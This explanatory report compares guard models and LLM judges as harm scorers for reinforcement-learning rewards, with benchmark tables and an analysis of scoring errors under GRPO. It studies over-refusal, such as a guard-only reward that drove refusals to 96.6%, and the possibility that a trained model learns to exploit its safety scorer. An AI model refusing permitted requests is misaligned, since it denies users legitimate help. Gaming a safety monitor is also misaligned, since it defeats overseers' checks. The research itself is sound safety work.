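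A guard's list of harm categories can also cover too much. Llama Guard's "specialized advice" category includes responses containing financial, medical or legal advice, so a sensible answer about a drug's side effects could lose reward. Developers can remove a category from the prompt, and the example code on Meta's model card removes this one. Meta also warns that judging defamation, intellectual property and elections may require up-to-date facts. A small guard with fixed parameters is a poor source of such facts, so the reward is least reliable in these categories.

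Most guards do not measure the quality of a safe response. OpenAI's rules penalise a refusal that lectures the user, but Llama Guard would normally label it "safe", as it would a kind refusal or a helpful answer. Some guards also detect refusals. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes WildGuard, a seven-billion-parameter guard from the Allen Institute for AI, as detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. Qwen3Guard also labels refusals. Llama Guard 3 1B and ShieldGemma 2B do not, so a developer who uses either needs a second scorer to discourage over-refusal.

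Llama Guard accepts new categories in its prompt, as an LLM judge does, but it may apply a category it never saw in training less accurately than the original 13. To add a fourteenth category to the 8B model, covering attempts to abuse a tool that runs code, Meta generated safe and unsafe examples and trained the model on them. In Meta's test of that category, the new model wrongly flagged 12.5% of harmless cases, compared with 67% for the previous version, though other changes to the model may account for part of the improvement. Google warns that ShieldGemma's results depend heavily on how the user words the safety principle.

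### Small guards since 2024

Guards usually still have a built-in list of harms. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) calls this the prevailing design and says current guards have one to nine billion parameters. *GLiGuard* (2026) likewise describes Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard as models that classify text under predefined taxonomies. Some newer guards are smaller. Qwen3Guard's smallest version has 0.6 billion parameters, and HaloGuard 1.0 comes in versions of 0.8 and 4 billion. According to *HaloGuard1 Gen 4B*, HaloGuard's developers wrote a "constitution" of 46 policies and used it to generate about 1.26 million training prompts. The accuracy they report is for classifying prompts, whereas a harm reward has to judge responses.

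Several 2026 releases no longer depend on a fixed list. SingGuard-2b, released in May, accepts written rules with each call, according to Featherless' *SingGuard-2b* (2026). The content moderation company Musubi announced PolicyLM-1.7B on 6 October. The model answers yes or no to whether content belongs to a given category, and Musubi claims it can apply a changed policy without retraining, according to Cadena 3's *Musubi lanza un modelo de decisión AI para moderación de contenido*.

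Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August, has the most convenient output for a reward. The user writes a yes/no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and Mistral says the model returns a calibrated probability in a single pass. To teach it to follow unfamiliar rules, Mistral trained it on about 54.1 million examples, some of which paired the correct category with a similar one that the model had to reject, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026) notes that it also detects refusals. In principle, it could score many of the propositions in a rule-based reward, although Mistral built it for moderation. Guards like these may make it possible to add a rule without new training data, but their developers report tests of them as classifiers, not as rewards.

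### How the Qwen Team built its guard

The Qwen Team trained a chatbot on its guard's verdicts, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how the team built the guard and gives the training results. The guard's prompt contains the task, the content policy, a definition of refusal, the conversation and the required output format. The policy has nine harm categories, one of which, jailbreaks, applies only to users' messages.

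About 59% of the training samples are for judging responses. Chatbots with safety training rarely write harmful answers, so the team generated many of the unsafe responses with a base model, which is trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. To stop the guard from relying on surface features, they paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". Several Qwen models, including Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-A22B, voted on the labels. Their combined labels reached an F1 above 0.9 on a human-labelled validation set.

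To create the "controversial" label, the team split the data in half and trained two guards on each half, varying the mix of safe and unsafe examples so that one leaned towards "unsafe" and the other towards "safe". Each pair then labelled the half it had not been trained on, and an example became "controversial" if the two guards' labels differed. A developer can count controversial responses as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), which gives some control over the content policy without retraining.

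### Training Qwen3-4B on the guard's verdicts

The trained model was Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter chatbot that can answer directly (non-thinking mode) or write out its reasoning first (thinking mode). The scorer was the four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. For a prompt $x$, reasoning $t$ and final answer $y$, the first reward was

$$r(x,t,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the guard labels both } t \text{ and } y \text{ "safe"} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

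This guard-only reward was strict, since a "controversial" label on either part also gave 0. It gave no credit for helpfulness. The second, hybrid reward added $H(x,y)$, a helpfulness score from a separate reward model, WorldPM-Helpsteer2:

$$r(x,t,y) = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, H(x,y)) & \text{if } t \text{ or } y \text{ is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, H(x,y)) & \text{if } y \text{ is a refusal} \\ H(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

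The guard supplied both the safety and the refusal labels. As an invented example, suppose a detailed harmful answer has a helpfulness score of 6, a polite refusal has 1, and a safe answer to the legitimate side of the request has 2. Their rewards are −10, −5 and 2. An answer that the guard labels unsafe cannot earn a reward above −10 however helpful it is, whereas in OpenAI's weighted sum enough helpfulness can outweigh harm. The formula does not make clear whether "controversial" counts as unsafe in the hybrid reward, as it did in the first one.

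*RUBAS* (2026), a paper on safety training for models that use software tools, tests a similar combination as a baseline. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard returns $G = 1$ for safe behaviour and $G = -1$ for unsafe behaviour, and a second score, $C$, measures whether the trained model completed the task. The reward is $C \cdot G - 0.5(1 - C)$. If $C$ is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, the model earns 1 for completing the task safely, −0.5 for not completing it, and −1 for completing it unsafely. Both formulas rank a refusal between a safe answer and a harmful one.

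The prompts for Qwen3-4B came from WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful requests, some direct and some written as jailbreaks. The team sampled eight responses to each prompt and dropped every prompt whose responses were all safe or all unsafe, because such groups give the algorithm nothing to compare. That left 13,700 samples for thinking mode and 6,700 for non-thinking mode. The team trained the model with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), an algorithm similar to GRPO that applies clipping to whole responses instead of single tokens.

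The test set contained 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. A large general model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507, judged safety, and WildGuard judged both safety and refusals. The last column gives the win rate on Arena-Hard-v2, which tests general response quality with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Mode | Training | Safe, Qwen3-235B judge | Safe, WildGuard | Refusals | Arena-Hard-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
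| Non-thinking | None | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Non-thinking | Guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Non-thinking | Hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Thinking | None | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| Thinking | Guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% | 11.7% |
| Thinking | Hybrid | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% |

With the guard-only reward, the model became almost perfectly safe by refusing 96.6% of prompts. This figure includes refusals of harmful prompts, which made up most of the test set and may have been right to refuse, so it is not an over-refusal rate. If it covers all 2,210 prompts, the model refused about 2,135 of them. Only 2,000 prompts were harmful, so the model must have refused at least about 135 of the 210 harmless ones, or 64%.

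The hybrid reward cut the refusal rate to 5.3%, lower than before training. Since about 90% of the test prompts were harmful, the model must have learned to respond to most harmful requests without refusing, such as by redirecting the user or giving only safe information. Some developers would not want this. OpenAI's behaviour policy, for example, calls for a brief, plain refusal of a request for malware, which the hybrid reward penalises.

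The hybrid reward also lowered accuracy in thinking mode, from 55.9% to 51.2% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and from 65.6% to 63.5% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. In non-thinking mode, both scores fell by about one point. The win rate on Arena-Hard-v2 rose in both modes, perhaps because the reward included helpfulness.

### Two evaluators, two safety rates

The Qwen Team did not use Qwen3Guard for the final safety evaluation because the trained model might have learned to exploit it. They used WildGuard and a Qwen3-235B judge instead. Both evaluations showed that hybrid training made the model much safer, but they differed on how safe it became. In non-thinking mode, WildGuard passed 98.1% of responses, while the Qwen3-235B judge passed 86.5%. The team quotes only WildGuard's figures in its summary of the result.

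The judge was already stricter than WildGuard before training, so this gap of 11.6 points does not show that the model learned to fool guards. Before training, WildGuard passed 64.7% and the judge 47.5%, a gap of 17.2 points. In thinking mode, the gap was 15.2 points before training and 14.0 after.

This does not rule out exploitation. Before training, the judge marked 52.5% of responses unsafe and WildGuard marked 35.3%, so WildGuard passed at least 32% of the responses that the judge rejected. After hybrid training, the judge marked 13.5% unsafe and WildGuard marked 1.9%, so WildGuard passed at least 85% of the responses that the judge rejected.

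Several explanations are possible. Training on one guard's verdicts removes the kinds of harm that guards detect, so the kinds they miss make up a larger share of what remains, even if the model learns no new way to get past them. The model may also have learned wording that both Qwen3Guard and WildGuard tend to pass. Or the remaining responses may be borderline ones that a strict judge rejects, which would be especially likely if the hybrid reward let "controversial" responses through. The overall percentages can't distinguish between these explanations, but human labels for the responses on which the evaluators disagreed, from before and after training, would help.

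The stricter judge is also not fully independent of the guard. It belongs to the same model family as Qwen3-235B-A22B, which helped label Qwen3Guard's training data, so the two models may miss the same harms. The 13.5% figure would exclude any harms that both the judge and the guard miss, and it would be too high if the judge were overly strict.

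## Which scores harm more accurately?

When a guard and a judge disagree about a response, human labels can show which is right, at least under the content policy the annotators followed. Public benchmarks contain thousands of these labels, but many are for users' prompts, and a harm reward has to score responses. A scorer can be more accurate on one than the other, so this comparison treats prompts and responses separately.

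### Guards on labelled responses

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares the Qwen guards with seven others on seven English sets of labelled responses. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for five guards on four of the sets, and each guard's average over all seven sets.

| Guard | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 60.4 | 44.2 | 62.4 | 86.3 | 62.2 |
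| Llama Guard 3 8B | 84.5 | 45.2 | 67.9 | 89.8 | 70.7 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.3 | 64.2 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 85.0 | 66.6 | 86.1 | 89.7 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 87.2 | 70.5 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 83.6 |

The Qwen3Guard rows use strict mode, which counts "controversial" responses as unsafe. The published averages of 82.0 and 83.9 are slightly higher because the Qwen Team used whichever mode scored better on each dataset.

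The smallest Qwen3Guard beats Llama Guard 3 by 11 points on average, although Llama Guard 3 has 13 times as many parameters. One of the seven sets is the Qwen Team's own, but the gap stays the same without it. Size alone therefore doesn't determine a guard's accuracy, though it helps a little within one family. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained guards of one, three and eight billion parameters on the same data and measured F1 on responses at 79.8, 81.4 and 81.6. In their tests, GuardReasoner, a family that writes out its reasoning before the label, rose from 79.0 at one billion parameters to 81.0 at eight billion. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 81.3 on the same responses without writing out its reasoning.

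Neither comparison includes Llama Guard 3 1B. Meta trained the compressed version of the 1B model to imitate the 8B model, so the 8B model's results here are probably a better guide to the 1B model's accuracy on other groups' data than the F1 of about 0.90 in Meta's own test.

The best setting for a guard can depend on whether it scores prompts or responses. In tests by Liu and colleagues, switching the smallest Qwen3Guard from strict to loose mode raised its F1 on prompts from 74.0 to 80.7 but lowered its F1 on responses from 79.2 to 78.0. Because a reward scores responses, a developer who chose the mode from prompt benchmarks would have chosen the worse one.

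### Prompted judges beside guards

The Qwen comparison has no prompted judges, but *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) tested both prompted judges and guard models. It used samples of 50 to 450 items from eight benchmarks, plus a separate set of responses to nine kinds of attack. Three annotators had labelled those responses under the safety policy of MLCommons, an industry group. The judges were Llama-3-70B and gpt-oss-20b, two open general-purpose models.

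Each model received a plain prompt from an earlier study of jailbreaks and a JailJudge benchmark prompt that asks the judge to reason. CourtGuard is a more elaborate judge. It retrieves relevant passages from written policies, then has one copy of a model argue that the response is dangerous and another argue that it is acceptable. After two rounds, a third copy gives the response two ratings from 1 to 3, one for breaking the rules and one for practical danger. A total of 5 or 6 means "unsafe", 4 means "borderline", and anything lower means "safe".

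| Scorer | Average F1, eight benchmarks | F1, attack responses | Recall, attack responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| WildGuard | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3-70B, plain prompt | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3-70B, reasoning prompt | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
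| gpt-oss-20b, plain prompt | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning prompt | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| CourtGuard with gpt-oss-20b | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Changing the prompt raised Llama-3-70B's score from 0.43, about level with the weakest guard in the table, to 0.84, about level with the best ordinary one. With the plain prompt, it missed almost four in five of the harmful attack responses. The prompt made much less difference to gpt-oss-20b, which reasons before answering anyway. An accuracy figure for "an LLM judge" therefore means little unless both the model and the prompt are given.

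The seven-billion-parameter WildGuard tied with the 70-billion-parameter judge on the eight benchmarks and clearly beat it on the attack responses. CourtGuard did slightly better than WildGuard on both, but it needs several long model calls per response. These results don't show how a frontier judge would compare, because neither Llama-3-70B nor gpt-oss-20b was close to the frontier in 2026.

### A good ranking with a bad threshold

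Judging by that table, ShieldGemma 2B may be close to useless for labelling responses as simply safe or unsafe. But F1 depends on where the developer draws the line between "safe" and "unsafe", whereas GRPO with a graded reward compares responses using the guard's scores themselves.

Researchers measure ranking with the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over every possible threshold and reaches 100 when every harmful example scores above every harmless one. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports F1 and this area for two small guards, averaged over six prompt and response datasets. ShieldGemma 2B has an F1 of 35.3 and an area of 77.3, while Granite Guardian 2B has an F1 of 70.1 and an area of 81.4. Granite Guardian's F1 is twice as high but its area is only four points higher, so most of the difference in F1 comes from the threshold. On a set of harmless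 prompts that look harmful, ShieldGemma was right 97.5% of the time and Granite Guardian 27.9%, so at their default settings ShieldGemma rarely flags content as harmful and Granite Guardian does so far too often.

A developer who turned ShieldGemma's label into a reward of 1 or 0 would give the full reward to most harmful responses. The probability of "Yes" would make a better reward, but the area of 77.3 doesn't guarantee a good one. That area measures how well the guard orders examples from many different prompts, while GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt, which may differ much less. Suleymanov and colleagues also report an area under a curve for each scorer, which is 0.52 for ShieldGemma 2B, where 0.5 is chance. In their results, this number always equals the average of the recalls on harmful and harmless responses. They therefore seem to have calculated it from the final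 labels, so it doesn't measure how well a scorer ranks responses.

### How much the judge's size matters

Mu and colleagues measured how a judge's accuracy on the propositions in OpenAI's rule-based reward changes with the judge's size. They ran four models on their 518 hand-labelled responses.

| Judge | Training compute, relative to the largest | Mean accuracy on propositions |
|---|---|---|
| Extra small | about 0.001% | 43.8% |
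| Small | about 0.1% | 68.1% |
| Medium | about 0.5% | 74.8% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% |

The smallest model did worse than chance on yes/no questions. The medium one got a quarter of them wrong, and scoring a response to a harmful prompt takes about 15 correct answers. The 93.6% figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers had refined the judge's prompts on the same 518 responses.

These were all prompted models. A small guard is trained for its single task on labelled examples, so the poor result for small judges doesn't apply to small guards. The result does suggest that a developer who wants to save money on a rule-based reward shouldn't simply replace the judge with a small general model.

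Mu and colleagues then trained a medium-sized chatbot with each judge. Safety stayed roughly level as the judge grew, while over-refusal fell. Small judges mostly encouraged refusal, which kept harmful content down. The style of refusals was good with the smallest judges, worse with the mid-sized ones, and good again with the largest. Mu and colleagues suggest that a mid-sized judge is accurate enough to teach the model to refuse less but not to teach it good style. Measuring safety alone would have missed most of the benefit of a better judge.

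### OpenAI's reasoning guards

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results on a harder task than a single yes-or-no judgment. Each model receives several content policies at once and classifies a text under all of them, earning credit only if every label matches the reference. The comparison includes gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model, and Safety Reasoner, a reasoning guard that OpenAI uses internally. The table also gives F1 on two public datasets, OpenAI's 2022 moderation data and ToxicChat, which consists of user messages to a chatbot.

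| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

A model that scores 46.3% can be much more accurate than that on each policy. If it judged each of five policies correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all five right on only 44% of texts. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies or texts, so the 120b model's three-point lead over gpt-5-thinking could be partly chance, and the 20b model's 0.4-point lead probably isn't meaningful. Nearly tying with gpt-5-thinking is still notable for a guard with only 20 billion parameters.

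Fine-tuning for the task made a much clearer difference. On the several-policy test, it added 13.8 points to gpt-oss-120b and 11.5 to gpt-oss-20b. Moving from 20 to 120 billion parameters without fine-tuning added 0.4. On the public sets, fine-tuning added 2.5 to 4.2 points. The several-policy test uses OpenAI's own policies and labels, so it may favour models that OpenAI trained to apply such policies.

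On ToxicChat, ordinary guards can match these scores without reading a policy. In loose mode, the Qwen Team measured an F1 of 77.7 for the smallest Qwen3Guard and 82.8 for the largest. In strict mode, they scored 65.1 and 68.9. The two companies ran their tests separately, so small differences between their results mean little, but the drop of around 13 points between modes needs an explanation.

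### Why the ranking changes between datasets

Each dataset applies its own content policy, so a scorer can score lower for correctly following a different one. Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes isolate this effect because they share the same parameters. The largest Qwen3Guard scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on Aegis, a set of prompts with strict labels, but 68.8 and 81.3 on OpenAI's more permissive moderation set.

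The Qwen Team found more of this inconsistency in prompt datasets than in response datasets. They suggest that some benchmarks are designed to let borderline prompts through, because the chatbot may still answer safely, while others are designed to stop any risky prompt at the start. Their averages fit this explanation, since picking the better mode for each dataset raises the largest guard's average by 3.8 points on prompts but only 0.3 on responses. The inconsistency therefore affects a reward, which scores responses, less than a filter on users' prompts.

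The same guard model can get very different F1 scores in different tests. *Bielik Guard* (2026) notes that Llama Guard 3 8B scored 0.939 on English responses in Meta's testing, but its average in the Qwen Team's was 0.707. On SafeRLHF, it scored 0.452 in the Qwen Team's test and 0.88 in one by Suleymanov and colleagues, who used a balanced sample of only 180 items. On XSTest, the Qwen Team's score was the higher one, at 0.898 against 0.61. Differences in sampling and in the share of harmful items can change F1 substantially even when the policy stays fixed, so a shared dataset name isn't enough to make scores from different papers comparable.

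Some labels are also disputable under any policy. In one JailJudge example, a chatbot explains how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs, and the dataset marks the answer safe. Suleymanov and colleagues call it unsafe because MLCommons' policy forbids presenting false information as fact when it could harm people. A guard trained on categories such as violence and hate might reasonably label the answer safe.

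A judge can apply the benchmark's policy, whereas an ordinary guard mostly applies the one it learned. This helps explain why gpt-oss-safeguard-20b rose from 0.78 on the eight benchmarks to 0.90 on the attack responses, where its prompt contained the same MLCommons categories that annotators had used for the labels. Adding OpenAI's usage policies to those of MLCommons also raised CourtGuard's accuracy on JailJudge from 84.0% to 88.7%, with the same model and debate.

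Mismatched policies can't explain every low score. Llama Guard 3 was trained on categories based on MLCommons' taxonomy, yet it scored only 0.60 on responses that annotators had labelled under the MLCommons policy. It seems to have missed harm that its own rules cover, perhaps because the attacks produce responses unlike those in its training data.

### One set of responses, three verdicts

OpenAI's tests on WildChat conversations show how far scorers can diverge when there are no human labels to check them against. Mu and colleagues took 790 prompts that OpenAI's moderation model had flagged as unsafe and sampled five responses per prompt from each trained chatbot. Three automatic scorers then estimated the share of safe responses.

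| Chatbot's training | OpenAI's LLM judge | OpenAI's moderation model | Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 69.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% |
| With human safety data | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| With rule-based reward | 96.0% | 95.9% | 95.2% |

For the helpful-only model, the judge marked 30.7% of responses unsafe and Llama Guard 2 marked 14.3%. Llama Guard 2 must have passed more than half of the responses that the judge marked unsafe. If the judge was right, a reward based on this guard would have left most of the harm in place. But the guard's lower count may partly reflect Meta's different definition of harm. The judge and the moderation model both apply OpenAI's rules, and OpenAI used that moderation model to choose the prompts. Without human labels on these responses, nobody can separate missed harms from differences in policy.

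The disagreement nearly disappears for the two safety-trained models, and Llama Guard 2 becomes slightly stricter than the judge. In the Qwen Team's experiment, by contrast, a judge remained much stricter than WildGuard after training. The chatbot that OpenAI trained on the judge's own verdicts could have learned to get good scores from the judge, but the chatbot trained on human ratings shows the same reversal, so that can't be the whole explanation. A simpler explanation is that most responses after training are clear refusals, which all three scorers recognise.

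### Whether judges follow the policy they receive

Using an LLM judge to apply a new rule makes sense only if the judge will follow that rule. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do this in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, using 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models fine-tuned for safety. In most of their tests the models scored prompts, but they found a consistent pattern when the models scored responses.

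They first removed the written definition of safety from the judge's prompt. Accuracy stayed within about two percentage points, which suggests that the judges had been using a notion of harm from their training. Next they changed the definition. One version counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even a request for support resources. On a multilingual set of 779 items, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed about 5%.

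A test that defined only ball sports as unsafe helped to find the cause. Most judges classified sports texts perfectly, so they could follow an unfamiliar rule. But Claude models and Cohere's Tiny Aya misclassified 15% to 45% of the dangerous texts unrelated to sport, which the rule made safe. Llama Guard and Nvidia's Nemotron guard also did poorly. The judges had trouble mainly with definitions that conflicted with their training.

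Replacing the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2", and removing all mention of safety from the prompt, more than doubled the number of verdicts that changed. Developers can make the same changes in a reward at no extra cost. OpenAI's propositions partly do this already, because whether a response contains an apology is unrelated to the judge's idea of danger. A proposition about disallowed content is related to that idea, so the judge may answer it by its own standards.

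Splitting a policy into single rules also seems to help. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark of how well models apply policies they are given, found that the gpt-oss-safeguard models did much better when they judged one rule at a time instead of a full policy. This supports Mu and colleagues' observation that models classify more reliably on narrow questions, though part of the gain may arise because a single verdict is easier to get right than a complete list of broken rules.

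Scorers that can read a policy do better in tests on policies they have never seen. In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) held back 20 categories of user input from training and wrote new policies for them. On this set, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b reached an F1 of 86.7 and Gemma-4-26b, a general model with no extra training, reached 88.8, compared with 77.5 for WildGuard and 73.7 for Llama Guard 3 8B. But the two ordinary guards had scored only about one point higher on standard benchmarks than on this set, so the new policies don't explain why they trailed. The held-back categories came from public safety datasets, and a general sense of harm probably covers much of them. The F1 of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b fell to 77.7 at its highest reasoning setting.

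A rule unrelated to safety is a better test of adaptability. Suleymanov and colleagues gave three scorers Wikipedia's policy on vandalism and 100 edits, half of them vandalism. CourtGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b each classified 90 edits correctly, and plain gpt-oss-20b classified 86. A difference of four edits is too small to rank the scorers, but all three could apply a rule outside the usual lists of harms.

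### Familiar harms and new rules

For a familiar harm with many labelled examples, such as hate speech or instructions for making explosives, a well-trained small guard is a sound first choice for accuracy. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard does better on labelled responses than several guards over ten times its size, and WildGuard performed comparably to much larger judges. A stronger judge than those tested might still do better. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat its reasoning guards, and suggests a dedicated classifier for more complex risks when accuracy matters most. This advice applies only to guards whose labels match the developer's content policy. ShieldGemma 2B's labels would be a poor reward even for harms on its list.

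For a new or detailed rule, a capable judge or a reasoning guard is the better starting point, since no labels exist to train an ordinary guard. Results from a different kind of task suggest that the harm categories need careful definitions. *SafePro* (2026) tested scorers on instructions to AI agents doing professional work in fields such as finance and real estate. With definitions of the harm categories in their prompts, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached F1 scores of 92.6 to 94.9. The reasoning guard gpt-oss-safeguard detected only 50.5% of cases on average, though this figure is not directly comparable with F1. All these scores are for prompts, and the same judges could do worse on responses.

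The lack of labeled examples for custom policies may be temporary. *BARRED* (2026) describes a method in which GPT-5-mini generates examples for a custom policy and other copies of GPT-5-mini debate whether each label is right. A small model with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters is then trained on the results. A guard trained this way can learn GPT-5-mini's mistakes as well as the policy.

Before using either kind of scorer for a new rule, a developer can test it on a few hundred labeled responses where the rule and the usual notion of harm disagree. In the experiment by Alloula and colleagues, the changed definitions affected only about 15% of the verdicts. A judge that ignored the new definition would have lost accuracy only on that share, and could easily have looked acceptable on a random sample.

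## What do scoring errors do to the trained model?

Scorers A and B are hypothetical, and either could be an LLM judge or a guard model. A catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. B catches 90% and wrongly flags 0.3%. If one response in a hundred is harmful, A labels 97.8% of responses correctly and B labels 99.6% correctly. The closeness of these figures is misleading because harm is so rare here that labeling every response safe would be 99% accurate, which is better than A.

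### When harm is rare

Suppose the trained model writes 10,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses caught | 80 | 90 |
| Missed harm | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms | 198 | 30 |
| All flagged responses | 278 | 120 |
| Share of flagged responses that are harmful | 29% | 75% |

B misses half as much harm as A and raises less than a sixth as many false alarms. Most of A's penalties fall on harmless responses because there are so many of them. A penalizes 2% of the 9,900 harmless responses, or 198, and 80% of the 100 harmful ones, or 80.

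The same scorer's flags are much more reliable when harm is common. If half of the 10,000 responses were harmful, A would flag 4,100, and 98% of those would be harmful. Successful training makes harmful responses rarer, so a growing share of the penalties falls on harmless text, even though the scorer has not changed. A developer who checks the flagged responses only at the start of a run will therefore overestimate how often later flags are correct.

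### One error in a group of eight

Suppose the model writes eight safe responses to a prompt. If the scorer passes them all, GRPO changes nothing. If the scorer wrongly flags one, the rewards are seven 1s and a 0, with a mean of 0.875 and a standard deviation of about 0.33. The flagged response gets an advantage of about −2.65 and the others get about +0.38, so the model becomes less likely to write the flagged response, even though it was safe.

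The chance of at least one false alarm in such a group is $1 - 0.98^8$, or about 15%, under A and $1 - 0.997^8$, or about 2.4%, under B. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, 7.7% of groups contain at least one harmful response, so false alarms from A would affect about twice as many groups as real harm does. The ratio could be higher in practice, since harm tends to cluster on certain prompts and so appears in fewer groups.

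False alarms also reduce correct penalties. A single harmful response among seven safe ones gets −2.65 if the scorer flags only that response. If the scorer also flags a safe response, both get −1.73. If it flags a safe response instead, the harmful one gets +0.38, as do the six other safe responses.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a formula for the average effect of such errors. If $m$ is the share of harmful responses that the scorer misses and $f$ is its false-alarm rate, the expected gap between the advantage of a safe response and that of a harmful one is

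$$\frac{1 - m - f}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. If the two error rates add up to 1, the gap is zero and the model learns nothing about harm. When half the responses to a prompt are harmful, the gap is 2.0 with a perfect scorer, 1.8 with B and 1.6 with A. When 1% are harmful, it is 10.1, 8.2 and 4.7. A thus preserves 79% of the perfect scorer's gap when harm is common but only 47% when it is rare, because its false alarms inflate $\sigma$. The formula fits large groups better than groups of eight.

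### Random errors and repeated ones

If a scorer's errors were random, they would slow training without pushing the model in any particular direction. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that for Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation, random errors multiply the average update by $1 - m - f$, which is 0.78 for A and about 0.90 for B. Because the KL penalty keeps its full strength, the model also settles at a worse point.

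Experiments in mathematics suggest that modest random scoring errors do little damage. In these experiments the scorer checks answers, so accepting a wrong answer is like missing harm, and rejecting a right one is like raising a false alarm. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with GRPO averaged 48.4 on six benchmarks when the rewards were correct, 47.8 when the scorer rejected 10% of right answers, and 46.8 when it accepted 10% of wrong ones.

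Developers who know the error rates can partly undo the effect of scoring errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) corrects each reward by subtracting the rate of wrongly accepted answers, then dividing by 1 minus the sum of the rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers. With error rates of 10% and 20%, the corrected runs came close to those with error-free rewards. Standard GRPO needs a further adjustment, according to *Noise-corrected GRPO*, because errors also distort the standard deviation it divides by.

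A harm scorer's errors are unlikely to be random in this way. A guard that reacts to the word "knife" will repeatedly flag good answers about sharpening kitchen knives, and each flag trains the model further towards deflecting the question. A scorer can also repeatedly miss harm, for example when a harmful response has the tone of a safety lecture. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, observes that GRPO amplifies whatever the scorer accepts, including errors. A correction based on overall error rates cannot identify which responses were scored wrongly, so it does not remove the repeated effect of these errors on training. Training with two scorers that have the same error rates can therefore produce quite different models.

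### Groups that teach nothing

GRPO learns about harm from a prompt only if the group contains both safe and harmful responses. If each response is safe with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group of $G$ responses is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, point out. With eight responses, that chance is 99% when $p$ is 0.5, 57% when it is 0.9 and 7.7% when it is 0.99. The formula is symmetric, so a model that is harmful 99% of the time on some prompt gets equally little from it. Eight refusals need no correction, but eight sets of bomb-making instructions do, and in both cases every advantage is zero.

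Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on harmful prompts with a safe/unsafe reward and found that half of the groups of eight responses were entirely unsafe. On difficult prompts, the harmful responses also became more varied during training. The researchers attribute this to the entropy bonus, a term often added to the objective to keep outputs diverse. When all advantages are zero, only this bonus and the KL penalty affect the model, and the bonus favours variety whether or not the responses are safe. Under their analysis, if the two terms have equal weight and the model can produce only two responses, both harmful, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the probabilities move towards 0.67 and 0.33.

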